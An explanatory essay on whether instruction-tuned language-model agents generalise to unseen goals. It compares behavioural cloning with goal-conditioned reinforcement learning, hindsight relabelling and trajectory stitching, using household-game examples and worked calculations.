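# Do instruction-tuned language models generalise to unseen goals as agents?

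## What an instruction-tuned agent is, and what counts as an unseen goal

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting its parameters until it predicts a very large body of text well. A pretrained model will continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort, since both occur on web pages. Instruction tuning trains the model to do what users ask. Developers collect pairs of an instruction and a good response, then train the model further to make those responses more probable. Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training that raises the probability of given target outputs.

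An instruction-tuned model by itself produces one reply and stops. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment, chooses an action and sees the result. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a flight. A language model can explain how to do it, while an agent built around one can use the airline's website to make the booking.

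Developers can fine-tune a model to act as an agent using records of someone achieving stated goals. No set of records covers everything a user might ask for, so it matters a good deal how the agent handles goals that the records lack. Most agents in use in 2026 have also had reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, so their successes alone don't show what supervised fine-tuning on such records contributes.

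### A cup, a sink and a desk

The example here is a text game modelled on *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a household simulator built for training agents on written commands. The model receives a goal, "put a clean cup on the desk", and an opening observation that lists the furniture: a cabinet, a countertop, a sink and a desk. The model outputs "go to cabinet 1", and the game replies that the cabinet is closed. The model outputs "open cabinet 1", and the next observation mentions a plate and a cup. Five more commands complete the goal: take the cup, go to the sink, clean the cup, go to the desk and put the cup down. If a command fails or changes nothing, the game replies "Nothing happens" without giving a reason.

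After every command, the program running the loop appends the command and the new observation to the model's input. When the model generates its sixth command, its input contains the goal, the five earlier commands and all the observations so far. The complete record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, and here the language model is the policy. It is goal-conditioned if the goal is one of its inputs, so that a different goal can lead to a different action in the same situation. With the cabinet open, for example, the model should be likely to take the cup if the goal is "put a clean cup on the desk" and the plate if the goal is "put a clean plate on the desk".

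### What the training loss scores

The records can come from a person, a hand-written program or a stronger model. Training then minimises a loss, a number that falls as the model gives the recorded actions more probability. In the form that Li, Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, use, with the current observation folded into the history, it is

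$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid h_t^i, g^i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $i$ runs over the $N$ trajectories and $t$ over the $T_i$ steps of each. The recorded action is $a$, the goal is $g$, and $h$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far. If the model assigns "take cup 1" a probability of 0.5 when the recorded player took the cup, that step adds about 0.69 to the loss. A probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. A command usually spans several tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. This method, which learns a policy from recorded actions without a reward, is called behavioural cloning.

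The formula has no term for whether a clean cup ended up on the desk. Suppose the cabinet held two cups and the recorded player took the left one. Shifting probability from the left cup to the right one, which would do just as well, raises the loss exactly as much as shifting the same amount to a useless command. Success affects training only through the choice of records, for instance when developers discard failed attempts.

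The loss also doesn't cover every token. In single-reply training, a mask usually excludes the prompt. *Aegis* (2025), a system for tracing errors among cooperating agents, computes its loss on response tokens only. For trajectories, the loss usually covers the agent's own reasoning and commands, while the goal and the observations serve only as context. *WebDancer* (2025), a web-searching agent, drops observations from the loss to keep outside feedback from interfering with learning. *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model* (2025) gives the related reason that a model might otherwise overfit to fixed strings of game text that have no bearing on the quality of a decision.

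So the model learns to use the goal only as far as the goal helps predict the next command. If every training episode in one kitchen had the same goal, the model could fit those episodes perfectly while ignoring the goal.

### Six ways for a goal to be new

An unseen goal is a goal absent from the fine-tuning data. That definition covers very different cases. Suppose every training goal is to put one or two objects, sometimes clean, hot or cool, in some place. The objects include cups, plates and watches, and the places include desks, shelves and a safe, but putting a cup in the safe is never a goal. It therefore counts as unseen, even though cups and the safe both appear in other training goals.

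| What is new | Household example | How it departs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Could you rinse a cup and leave it on my desk?" | Same outcome, unfamiliar sentence |
| Object | "Put a clean vase on the desk" | No training goal mentions a vase |
| Combination | "Put a clean cup in the safe" | Cups and the safe both occur, never together |
| Length | "Put five clean cups on the desk" | Training stops at two objects |
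| Kind of outcome | "Leave nothing on the desk" | Every training goal puts something somewhere; this one asks for an absence |
| Environment | "Put a clean cup on the desk", in a house with another layout | Familiar goal, unfamiliar rooms |

Published tests use the word "unseen" for several of these. In ALFWorld it refers to the environment. The "unseen" test set has 134 tasks in rooms that were not used in training, but all six task types occur among the 3,553 training tasks, and the pairings of object and place may be familiar too. The "novel tasks" of Li and colleagues are new combinations. For example, plates and fridges both appear in training goals, but putting a plate inside the fridge is a goal only in the test. Their "novel scenes" have objects placed at random, so an apple may be in the dishwasher.

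Zhang and colleagues complain of this looseness in their survey and propose four levels of generalisation: instruction, task, environment and domain. The instruction level corresponds to new wording. The task level is too coarse here because it would group together new objects, combinations, lengths and kinds of outcome, and an agent could easily manage the vase but fail on the five cups.

Test goals are often new in more than one way. Shridhar and colleagues gave their agent goals in people's own words, with 66 verbs and 189 nouns that were not in the training templates. Success fell from 19% to 8% in familiar rooms and from 10% to 3% in new ones. Some of the nouns were new names for familiar things, such as "washcloth", so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from unfamiliar wording and how much from unfamiliar objects. The agent was also very small by present standards, and a current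 model would probably handle most of the rewording.

An unseen set may also be harder. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general-purpose model, on two benchmarks without giving it any lessons from their training tasks. It scored 94.4% on ALFWorld's seen set and 94.3% on its unseen set, but on PlanCraft, a Minecraft crafting game, it scored 72.3% and 56.3%. Lack of practice on PlanCraft's training tasks can't explain that gap, since the model had none for either set. A fine-tuned agent's drop between seen and unseen sets therefore means little without a measurement of the same model's drop without fine-tuning.

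### Unseen in fine-tuning, familiar from pretraining

No fine-tuning example mentions a vase, but the pretraining text certainly does, and it includes many descriptions of people washing breakable things in sinks. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) tested how well pretrained models could plan household activities such as "Watch TV" with no further training. It used 88 activities held out from a collection of 292. These were new relative to the worked examples in the prompt, but we can't claim they were new to a model trained on much of the web.

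The problem gets worse as benchmarks age. ALFWorld has been public since 2020, and a recent model may well have been pretrained on its templates and even complete walkthroughs. Researchers therefore need to specify the stage of training in which a goal was unseen. Fine-tuning data is usually small enough to search, but pretraining data is often large and not public, which is a good reason to test agents on outcomes invented for the purpose.

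### Three explanations of success

Suppose a fine-tuned agent does put the clean cup in the safe. It may have succeeded because the goal resembles its training data. That data contains many trajectories that wash a cup and many that put something in the safe, so an agent that reproduces nearby patterns will succeed. If this explanation is right, success should fall as goals become less like the training examples. New wording should reduce success only a little, while asking for five cups or an empty desk should reduce it a lot. Surface changes should also reduce it, even when the task stays the same.

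Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested surface changes by renaming the commands. They kept the tasks and the effects of each command the same, and left a description of every command in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B solved 46% of their ALFWorld tasks with the original names, 47% with synonyms and 52% with meaningless symbols. After fine-tuning on trajectories, it did better with the original names (51%) but worse with synonyms (36.5%) and symbols (37.5%). The goals did not change, so the test shows that the agent relies on familiar commands but leaves open whether it relies on familiar goals in the same way.

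Another explanation is that the model already had the ability before fine-tuning, which only exposes it by teaching the format of the game. If so, a modest number of examples should be enough, and a careful prompt without fine-tuning should work almost as well. Success should depend on how familiar a goal is from pretraining, so the vase should be easy however few vases the fine-tuning data contains. The general form of this idea is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises the usual evidence, which is that about 1,000 examples can be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant, and that the changes mostly affect stylistic tokens.

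Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the claim measurable. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, they define the complexity of the task given a model with weights $\theta$ as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it can use those weights:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

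Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. In the experiments, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and further training cut that by orders of magnitude. Whether a capability is "already there" after pretraining is therefore a matter of degree, and critics of the hypothesis point to tasks on which performance keeps rising through extensive fine-tuning. The experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, none of which involves acting in an environment.

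A model that scores low before fine-tuning may still have the ability being tested. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical at that stage, so they propose tracking how the model learns. For each training example, they take the model's prediction loss just before training on it and subtract the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum of these differences estimates how much generalisable information training added to the parameters. So far, the support for this argument comes from theory and toy models.

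The remaining explanation, and the most ambitious, is that the model learns a procedure from many pairs of goal and trajectory. Given a described outcome, it identifies what must be true at the end and finds commands that make it true. An agent with such a procedure should cope with outcomes that appeared in neither fine-tuning nor pretraining. If it is told that a cup counts as "blick" once somebody cools it and then washes it, and is asked to put a blick cup on the desk, it should visit the fridge before the sink. Renaming the commands should do little harm if the agent still has their descriptions. Training on more varied goals should help more than training on extra examples of the same few goals.

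Pretraining may have already taught the model this procedure, which would make the last two explanations hard to distinguish. Testing the same model on the blick cup before and after fine-tuning, with equally good prompts, can separate them.

To follow a procedure of this kind, an agent also needs some knowledge of what each command does, and standard training may weaken that knowledge. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 50,000 trajectories from a computer terminal, where observations made up about 45% of the tokens. When they scored only the agent's own tokens, the model became worse at predicting the terminal's output than before fine-tuning. Scoring the observations as well prevented this, but success rates straight after fine-tuning were about the same (4.5% and 4.4% of single attempts for the smaller model on a set of 89 terminal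 tasks). I don't think the worse predictions prove that the agent had lost track of consequences, because a model can presumably know that a command deletes a file without predicting the exact text on the screen.

The three explanations can all be partly true of one agent. In the renaming test of Gu and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the success rate of another model, Gemma3-12B, on ALFWorld from 22.5% to 46% with the original command names. With synonyms, the fine-tuned model still did better than the model without fine-tuning (31.5% against 25%), so part of what it had learned still helped. With meaningless symbols, it did worse than the model without fine-tuning (13% against 27%). Testing only the original names would have shown the rise to 46%, but not how much of it depended on those names.

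## How goal conditioning in reinforcement learning differs from imitation

Reinforcement learning (RL) had goal-conditioned policies long before anyone fine-tuned a language model on trajectories. For example, a policy controlling a simulated robot arm can take a target position as part of its input and push a box there. A language model can similarly take "put a clean cup on the desk" as input, but the training differs. Behavioural cloning makes recorded actions more probable, while RL makes actions more probable when they lead to reward.

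### Goals, rewards and values

RL theory describes an environment as a set of states, a set of actions and the probability of each next state after each action. A goal-conditioned decision process adds a set of goals and a reward function $R(s,a,g)$, which gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. In the household game, the reward could be 1 for the command that puts a clean cup on the desk and 0 for every other command. A language model playing the game can't see the whole house, so the history of commands and observations replaces the state.

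Training searches for the policy $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ with the highest expected total reward, averaged over goals. Apart from small differences in notation, this is the objective that Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, use:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot\mid\cdot,g)}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,g)\Big]$$

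The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Unlike the instruction-tuning loss, this formula has a term for whether a clean cup ended up on the desk.

The value function $V(s,g)$ is the expected discounted reward for goal $g$ from state $s$ onwards. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a perfect player is standing at the cabinet with an unwashed cup. "Put a clean cup on the desk" takes four more commands and the reward comes with the fourth, so the value is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. "Put a cup on the desk" takes only two, so the same state has a value of 0.9 for that goal. $Q(s,a,g)$ gives the value of taking action $a$ first. An agent with an accurate $Q$ for perfect play only has to choose the action with the highest value.

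Earlier systems learned a separate value function for each goal, so they had none for a new goal. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced these with a single function that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. To train it, they first arrange known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and find a short vector for every row and column so that combining the two vectors gives back the value. They then train one network to produce the state vectors from descriptions of states, and another to produce the goal vectors from descriptions of goals. The second network can produce a vector for a new goal, which gives that goal a value in every state.

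Schaul and colleagues trained a value function on half of the possible goal positions in a small maze, and its estimates were good enough to be useful on the other half. In a maze with four rooms, a function trained only on goals in three of them could also guide an agent to goals in the fourth. The conditions were favourable because the training data contained correct values, the goals were positions described in the same way as states, and states in the fourth room appeared in training, though never as goals.

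Maximising reward on the training goals only constrains what the policy does for those goals, so RL alone doesn't explain this generalisation. For an unseen goal, the result depends on how the network extrapolates, as it does for an instruction-tuned model. One advantage of RL is that if a program can check whether a new goal has been met, the agent can practise it and get a reward without anyone having to demonstrate it.

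### Relabelling a failed attempt

Practice is slow to pay off when rewards are rare. A policy that issues random commands will almost never wash a cup and put it on the desk, so nearly every attempt earns 0, and training can't tell good commands from bad ones. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, dealt with this by giving each attempt extra goals after the fact. Suppose the agent was supposed to put a clean cup on the desk but left it on the countertop. The procedure goes as follows:

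1. Store every step of the attempt with the original goal and its reward, which is 0 throughout.
2. Pick a goal that the attempt did achieve, such as "put a clean cup on the countertop".
3. Recompute the rewards for that goal, so that the last command now earns 1, and store the steps again under the new goal.
4. Train $Q$ on a random sample of the stored steps, including both the original and the relabelled ones.

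This works because the goal has no effect on how the environment responds. Opening the cabinet reveals the cup whatever the agent was trying to do. In a common version of step 4, training moves $Q(s,a,g)$ towards

$$R(s,a,g)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g)$$

where $s'$ is the state after the action. The second term uses the best next action according to the current estimates, even if the agent did something else in that attempt. Training can therefore join the start of one attempt to the end of another, which is called stitching.

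Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the idea on a string of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the goal is to reach a given target string. A standard RL algorithm could solve the task only up to 13 bits, while the same algorithm with relabelling solved it up to 50. There are about $10^{15}$ strings of 50 bits, so the agent must have reached targets that never came up in training. Those targets were new combinations of familiar parts, in the terms of the previous section's table.

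### Keeping the goal and dropping the reward

Once every attempt has a goal that it achieved, it's tempting to treat it as a demonstration and skip the reward altogether. Goal-conditioned supervised learning does exactly this. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, give its objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t,g')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,g')\big]$$

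where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded steps and $g'$ is usually a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt. This is the instruction-tuning loss with the sign reversed and a different source of goals.

Decision Transformer, a related method, trains a model to predict each action from the current state and the total reward that followed, which serves as the goal label (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022, *You Can't Count on Luck*). The developer then enters a high total and runs the actions the model predicts. Both methods are outcome-conditioned imitation, meaning behavioural cloning in which the goal label is something that happened later in the same trajectory.

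Dropping the reward loses some information. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues give the example of a robot that sets out from point A for point B and ends up at point C. Relabelling turns the trip into an example of how to reach C. The training data then no longer record that these actions were a bad way to reach B. Hindsight experience replay keeps this information because it also stores the attempt under its original goal. Zhang and colleagues' method restores it without an external reward. It learns to estimate how close two states are, then makes actions less likely when they ended far from the original goal.

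| | Instruction tuning on trajectories | Outcome-conditioned imitation | Goal-conditioned RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the goal? | A person or program, before the attempt | The attempt itself, through its outcome | A person or program; relabelling can add more |
| Does anything check success? | Only if developers filter the records | The label is true by construction | Yes, the reward function |
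| Do failures teach anything? | No, and the model copies any that remain | Only how to reach the outcome they had | Yes, they lower the value of the actions involved |
| What does training optimise? | Probability of the recorded actions, given the instruction | Probability of the recorded actions, given the outcome | Expected reward |
| Whose attempts supply the data? | Usually a person's, a program's or a stronger model's | Any policy's, often the agent's own | Usually the agent's own, sometimes recorded ones |

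Goal-conditioned RL differs from instruction tuning in its training signal, whether the goal is a sentence or a set of coordinates. RL can use language goals as long as something can check whether the agent has achieved them. Matthews and colleagues trained agents in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode, with 512 goals such as "collect 1 wood". A program can verify each one from what the agent observes. Developers do something similar when they give a language model a written task, let it try and reward it if the result passes a test.

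The Craftax work also shows that a goal-conditioned agent may be unable to accept new goals. One of the networks outputs values for all 512 goals on a fixed list at once, and the agent uses the values for the goal it is given, so it cannot pursue a goal that isn't on the list.

### What imitating successes leaves out

Suppose recorded players chose between two actions, A and B, in 100 attempts. They chose A 20 times and reached the goal in 18 of those attempts (90%). They chose B 80 times and reached the goal in 40 of those attempts (50%). Their overall success rate was 58%.

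A developer who trains a model only on the successes has 58 records, and A was chosen in 18 of them. The model learns to choose A with probability 18/58, or 31%, and succeeds about 62% of the time. Always choosing A would maximise success, at 90%.

B dominates the successful records because the players tried it so often. The evidence against B is in the 42 failures, 40 of which used it, but the developer threw all 42 away. More data of the same kind would not help, since the proportions would stay the same.

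Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, derive the general rule from Bayes' theorem. If $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the recorded players chose an action, then perfect outcome-conditioned imitation gives

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)\propto Q(s,a,g)\,\beta(a\mid s)$$

In the example, the weights are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for A and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for B. RL would search for the action with the largest $Q$, however rarely the players chose it.

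Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that, for a single decision, the relative gain from imitating successes equals the variance of the actions' success rates, weighted by how often players chose each action, divided by the square of the average success rate. Here that is 0.0256/0.3364, or 7.6%, which raises the success rate from 58% to 62.4%. In Russo's own example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and players choose them equally often. Imitating successes then raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain. His result also shows that exact imitation of successes can never lower the success rate, at least when there is one fixed definition of success.

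Repeating the process helps. If each new policy makes its own attempts and trains on the successes, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each round. The probability of choosing A goes from 31% to 45%, 59%, 72% and 83% over the next four rounds. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under fairly mild assumptions, repeating the process approaches the best policy that uses only actions the original players sometimes took. If they never chose A, more rounds will not introduce it. This is less of a barrier in principle for a language model, which gives at least a little probability to almost any command, but a good command with a probability of one in a million may never come up in practice.

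At this point the distinction between imitation and RL becomes less clear. Russo shows that if the policy makes fresh attempts after every small update, imitating its successes changes the parameters in exactly the same direction as REINFORCE, a standard RL algorithm. Whose attempts the training uses and how often the developer replaces them therefore matter more than whether the developer calls it "supervised". Fine-tuning is much closer to RL when it runs for many rounds on the model's own successes than when it runs for a single round on someone else's.

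### Accidents and luck

Russo's guarantee covers one goal at a time. With several goals, relabelling can produce a policy that is worse than the one that generated the data. Suppose the left cabinet holds a cup 80% of the time and a plate otherwise, while the right cabinet has the opposite odds. A player opens one cabinet and takes what's inside. Half of the players want a cup and half want a plate. They all play as well as possible by opening the cabinet more likely to hold what they want, and 80% succeed.

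If we relabel every attempt with the object the player got, 50 of the 100 attempts are labelled as cup attempts, 40 from the left cabinet and 10 from the right. A policy that imitates these will open the left cabinet 80% of the time when asked for a cup, and will get one in 68% of tries. Although the players were perfect, training on their relabelled records makes the policy worse, because ten people who wanted a plate now count as examples of how to find a cup.

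Eysenbach and colleagues explain this by splitting outcome-conditioned imitation into two steps. The first averages the actions players took in a state, regardless of their goals, and the second gives more weight to actions that led to the requested outcome. The second step always improves the policy, but the first can worsen it by a larger amount. In their example, the resulting policy is about 13% worse than the original policies, and they prove that in some environments repeating the process makes the policy worse every time. Their modified method guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

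This is consistent with Russo, who compares against the averaged behaviour. In the cabinet example, that behaviour gets a cup only 50% of the time, so 68% is an improvement. But the players were using the goal, so the fair comparison is with their 80%. A drop below the players' success rate is most likely when different goals call for different actions in the same states. This is often true for a household agent, since nearly every task starts in front of the same cabinets.

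Luck in the training data causes trouble even without relabelled goals. Paster and colleagues describe a game with three actions, chosen equally often in the data. One always gives a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that gives 1 half of the time but averages −2.5. If a developer sets a Decision Transformer's target total to 1, a third of the matching records are lucky gambles, so the model gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. The model they trained on this game scored −0.02, while a value-based RL method scored 1.0.

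Their remedy keeps the imitation but changes the label. They group trajectories by what the agent did rather than how lucky it was, then label each trajectory with its group's average reward. A lucky gamble now has the label −2.5, and asking for a reward of 1 gives the safe action. This method also scored 1.0 on the game. On Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.80 for ordinary return-conditioned imitation and 0.61 for the value-based method. These results suggest that a poor choice of label caused much of the failure, and that RL isn't automatically better.

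Luck matters less if the same actions always have the same results, because a sequence that worked once will work again. Russo notes that this is the case for a language model writing a single reply, since each token it chooses is added to the text. But an agent that has to guess which cabinet contains the cup can succeed with one guess and fail with the same guess the next time.

### When the labels come from an expert

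Instruction tuning usually starts from better records than these, because the recorded player already knows how to achieve the goal. If the A/B records came from an expert who always chose A, a policy that cloned them perfectly would also always choose A and succeed 90% of the time. Training would not need failures or a reward, because the expert had already compared the options. The accidental cups would also disappear, since each record would keep the player's actual goal.

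Imitation makes the expert's performance the target. If the expert chose a worse action out of habit, the clone will choose it too, and the loss will not count this as a mistake. In *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019) overcame this limit on simulated robot tasks by combining demonstrations with RL. They started with 20 demonstrations per task and gradually reduced the weight on imitation during training, which allowed the agent to outperform the expert.

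Ding and colleagues also relabelled the expert's demonstrations, treating each state the expert passed through as a goal. If an expert takes the fastest route to the desk and passes the sink, the first part of the route is also the fastest way to the sink. Each demonstration then provides examples of how to reach every state along it, which is most useful when demonstrations are few. The argument depends on the expert taking close to the fastest route.

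It also depends on the goal being a complete state, which language goals rarely are. Suppose an expert takes the shortest path to a clean cup on the desk by washing a cup and putting it there. "Put a cup on the desk" accurately describes the result, but a model trained on that label would learn to wash the cup even when not asked to.

### Jang's case for asking

Imitation seems to be a simpler substitute for RL when the labels are good. The roboticist Eric Jang went further in *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), arguing that a model trained with supervised learning on enough varied behaviour might generalise to the behaviour a developer wants, and that this could be easier than optimising for that behaviour directly.

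Jang starts from the premise that large amounts of diverse data do more for generalisation than clever algorithms. If so, the best training method is the one that can use the most data, and he thought supervised learning was clearly ahead on that measure. In RL, the developer has to estimate how well the current policy performs before improving it. Measuring a robot's success rate on one task to within a couple of percentage points can take thousands of trials, and a general-purpose robot might have millions of tasks. Learning values from recorded data avoids these trials, but Jang considered it unstable in large networks, and some of his colleagues had found it harder to get working on robots than plain behavioural cloning.

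Jang therefore suggested training one model on the behaviour of many policies, good and bad, with a description of each. To get a behaviour for a goal $g^\star$, developers would train the model on many related goals, excluding $g^\star$, then give it $g^\star$ and rely on it to generalise. He was predicting that supervised training can produce agents that handle unseen goals. He recommended natural language for the descriptions because people can combine clauses freely to describe almost anything about an attempt. His evidence included AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its developers found that imitating players of all levels, with the skill level as an input, worked better than imitating only experts.

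The A/B example shows how much Jang's proposal depends on the description, though it doesn't refute the proposal. Asking for "an attempt that succeeded" yields A only 31% of the time. If each player always made the same choice and the label gave the player's long-run success rate, asking for "a player who succeeds 90% of the time" would yield A every time. This is probably why skill labels help in StarCraft.

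A harder test would be to ask for a player who succeeds 99% of the time when the training records contain no such player. The training loss doesn't determine how the network would respond. Jang was betting that a large enough network would extrapolate sensibly. He pointed to a method that learned to rank attempts by quality and could then recognise when an attempt was better than any in its training data. But recognising a better attempt is easier than producing one, so this supports his bet only modestly.

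His practical complaint about RL is also dated. Most agents in use in 2026 were trained with RL, so developers have found ways to make it work at scale. But they apply it to models that have already learned from an enormous amount of text through supervised prediction, which fits his broader point about data quite well.

### Relabelling instructions

Jang's essay describes robotics researchers who took arbitrary recordings, had people describe afterwards what had happened, and cloned the behaviour with the description as the goal. *The Wisdom of Hindsight* (2023) applied this kind of relabelling to language models. When a check finds that the model's response doesn't fit the instruction, the developer rewrites the instruction to match the response and uses the new pair for supervised fine-tuning. For example, a wrong answer to a sum becomes a correct response to "give a wrong answer to this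 sum".

A simpler and now much more common practice is to sample several responses, discard the bad ones and fine-tune on the rest with the original instruction. Russo describes this as a core part of training language models after pretraining. Relabelling instead keeps the failures and changes their instructions, which provides far more data when an agent rarely succeeds. It also adds goals that nobody thought to write down, so it could widen the range of goals in training, which ought to help with unseen ones.

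Choosing the description is difficult because a trajectory that ends with a clean cup on the countertop also satisfies "open a cabinet", "leave the desk empty" and many other instructions, and it is a poor example of how to do most of them. In *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020) worked on this problem for simulated robots whose tasks combined several aims, such as reaching a place while saving energy. They compared each new attempt with earlier ones on each of a random set of candidate tasks, then relabelled it with the task on which it ranked highest.

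The same rule would suit language agents. It would reject "leave the desk empty" as a label for the cup trajectory, because doing nothing in a house where the desk was already empty would have met that goal faster. But the rule requires a way to score any attempt against any candidate instruction, which amounts to a reward function. A developer who had one could pass the relabelled attempts to an RL algorithm, as Li and colleagues did.

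## What theory says about goals missing from the data

Relabelling adds goals to the training data, but only goals that some attempt reached from its own starting point. Suppose half of the recorded players took a cup from the cabinet, washed it and put it on the desk. The other half took a cup from the countertop, washed it at the same sink and put it in the safe. A user wants the cup from the cabinet washed and put in the safe. The records contain every step of the solution, but no single record contains all of them, so relabelling one record at a time will never produce an example of this task.

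Solving this task requires stitching, which means joining parts of different trajectories. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, point out that researchers use the word loosely. It can mean finding a good route that is rare in the data, or improving on the policies that collected the data. Here, as in their paper, it means solving a start-and-goal pair that never occurs within one trajectory, although the start and the goal each occur often. On this view, stitching is a form of generalisation because the pair is a new combination of familiar parts.

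### Five states and a missing row

Ghugare and colleagues illustrate the problem with an environment of five states and two actions, up and right. One player starts in state 2, moves up to state 3 and then up to state 5. Another starts in state 1, moves right to state 3 and then right to state 4. States 4 and 5 are dead ends. The task is to get from state 2 to state 4, which requires moving up and then right. In the household version, state 2 is the cup in the cabinet, state 3 is the clean cup at the sink and state 4 is the cup in the safe.

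Outcome-conditioned imitation, which uses later states of the same trajectory as goals, gets these training examples:

| Current state | Goal | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 or 5 | up |
| 1 | 3 or 4 | right |
| 3 | 5 | up |
| 3 | 4 | right |

The table has no row for state 2 with goal 4, so a policy can fit the table perfectly and still take any action in that case. Two simple rules agree with every row they apply to, but "in state 2, go up" gives the right action for the missing case and "if the goal is 4, go right" gives the wrong one. The training loss is the same whichever rule the policy follows there.

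Ghugare and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on a very similar five-state problem, using ten different random seeds. Three runs solved the missing state-goal pair and seven failed. The successful policies went up from the starting state whatever the goal was, while the failed ones went right for that goal whatever the state was. When they changed the data so that the correct action in the starting state depended on the goal, all ten runs failed. In a seven-state version, the same kind of change reduced the number of successful runs from ten out of ten to none.

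These successes are a problem for testing agents because a policy that ignored its goal passed a test of an unseen goal. To rule this out, a test needs at least two goals that require different actions from the same starting point.

Value learning fills in the missing row differently. Moving right from state 3 reaches goal 4 and earns 1, so that action has a value of 1. Training can then compute the value, for goal 4, of the recorded step up from state 2 to state 3. The step earns nothing itself, but the best next action is worth 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the step is worth 0.9. As with hindsight relabelling, it makes no difference that the player who took that step was heading for state 5. Dynamic programming computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the version that uses recorded or newly collected steps.

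### Why more recordings don't fill the gap

It's natural to expect the missing pair to turn up eventually if developers record enough attempts. It won't, if the new attempts come from the same sources. Let $h$ stand for which player made a recording and $\beta_h$ for that player's policy. Let $\beta$ be the policy that results from pooling all the recordings and cloning them without goals. Write $p(s)$ for how often a policy visits a state and $p(g\mid s)$ for how often it goes on to reach $g$ from there, with later visits counting for less. Ghugare and colleagues prove that for some states and goals

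$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[p^{\beta_h}(g\mid s)\,p^{\beta_h}(s)\big]\;\neq\;p^{\beta}(g\mid s)\,p^{\beta}(s)$$

The left side describes the pairs that training draws, and the right side describes the pairs that the pooled policy would produce. For state 2 and goal 4, the left side is 0 because neither player ever goes from state 2 to state 4. The right side is positive because the pooled policy goes from state 2 up to state 3, where half of the recordings go right, so it reaches state 4 half of the time.

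Training and testing differ in the pairs of states and goals. This is easy to miss because an older theorem guarantees that the pooled policy visits each state as often as the players do on average. Each player picks a destination once and keeps to it, but the pooled policy in effect picks again at every step, so it can start on one player's route and finish on the other's.

A million more recordings from the same two players would leave the left side at 0. The standard guarantees of supervised learning apply to new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples, and that process never produces this pair. Recordings from a third player who sometimes goes from state 2 to state 4 would solve the problem. This gives developers a reason to look for more varied sources before collecting more data from the same ones.

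These arguments prove that nothing in the supervised training objective makes a network succeed on a missing pair. It may still succeed, but only because of how it generalises.

### Mazes that require stitching

Outcome-conditioned methods scored well on the maze tasks in D4RL, a public collection of recorded trajectories that was partly meant to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-and-goal pairs in the test already occurred in training, so a method could score well without stitching. Before their work, the experimental evidence had seemed to favour imitation.

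They recorded new data in the same mazes, three layouts for a rolling ball and three for a four-legged robot. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. In the test, the agent started in one region and had to reach a goal in another. They also varied the direction of travel, because in the old data an agent's position often predicted its direction. For instance, the policy always moved right in one corridor.

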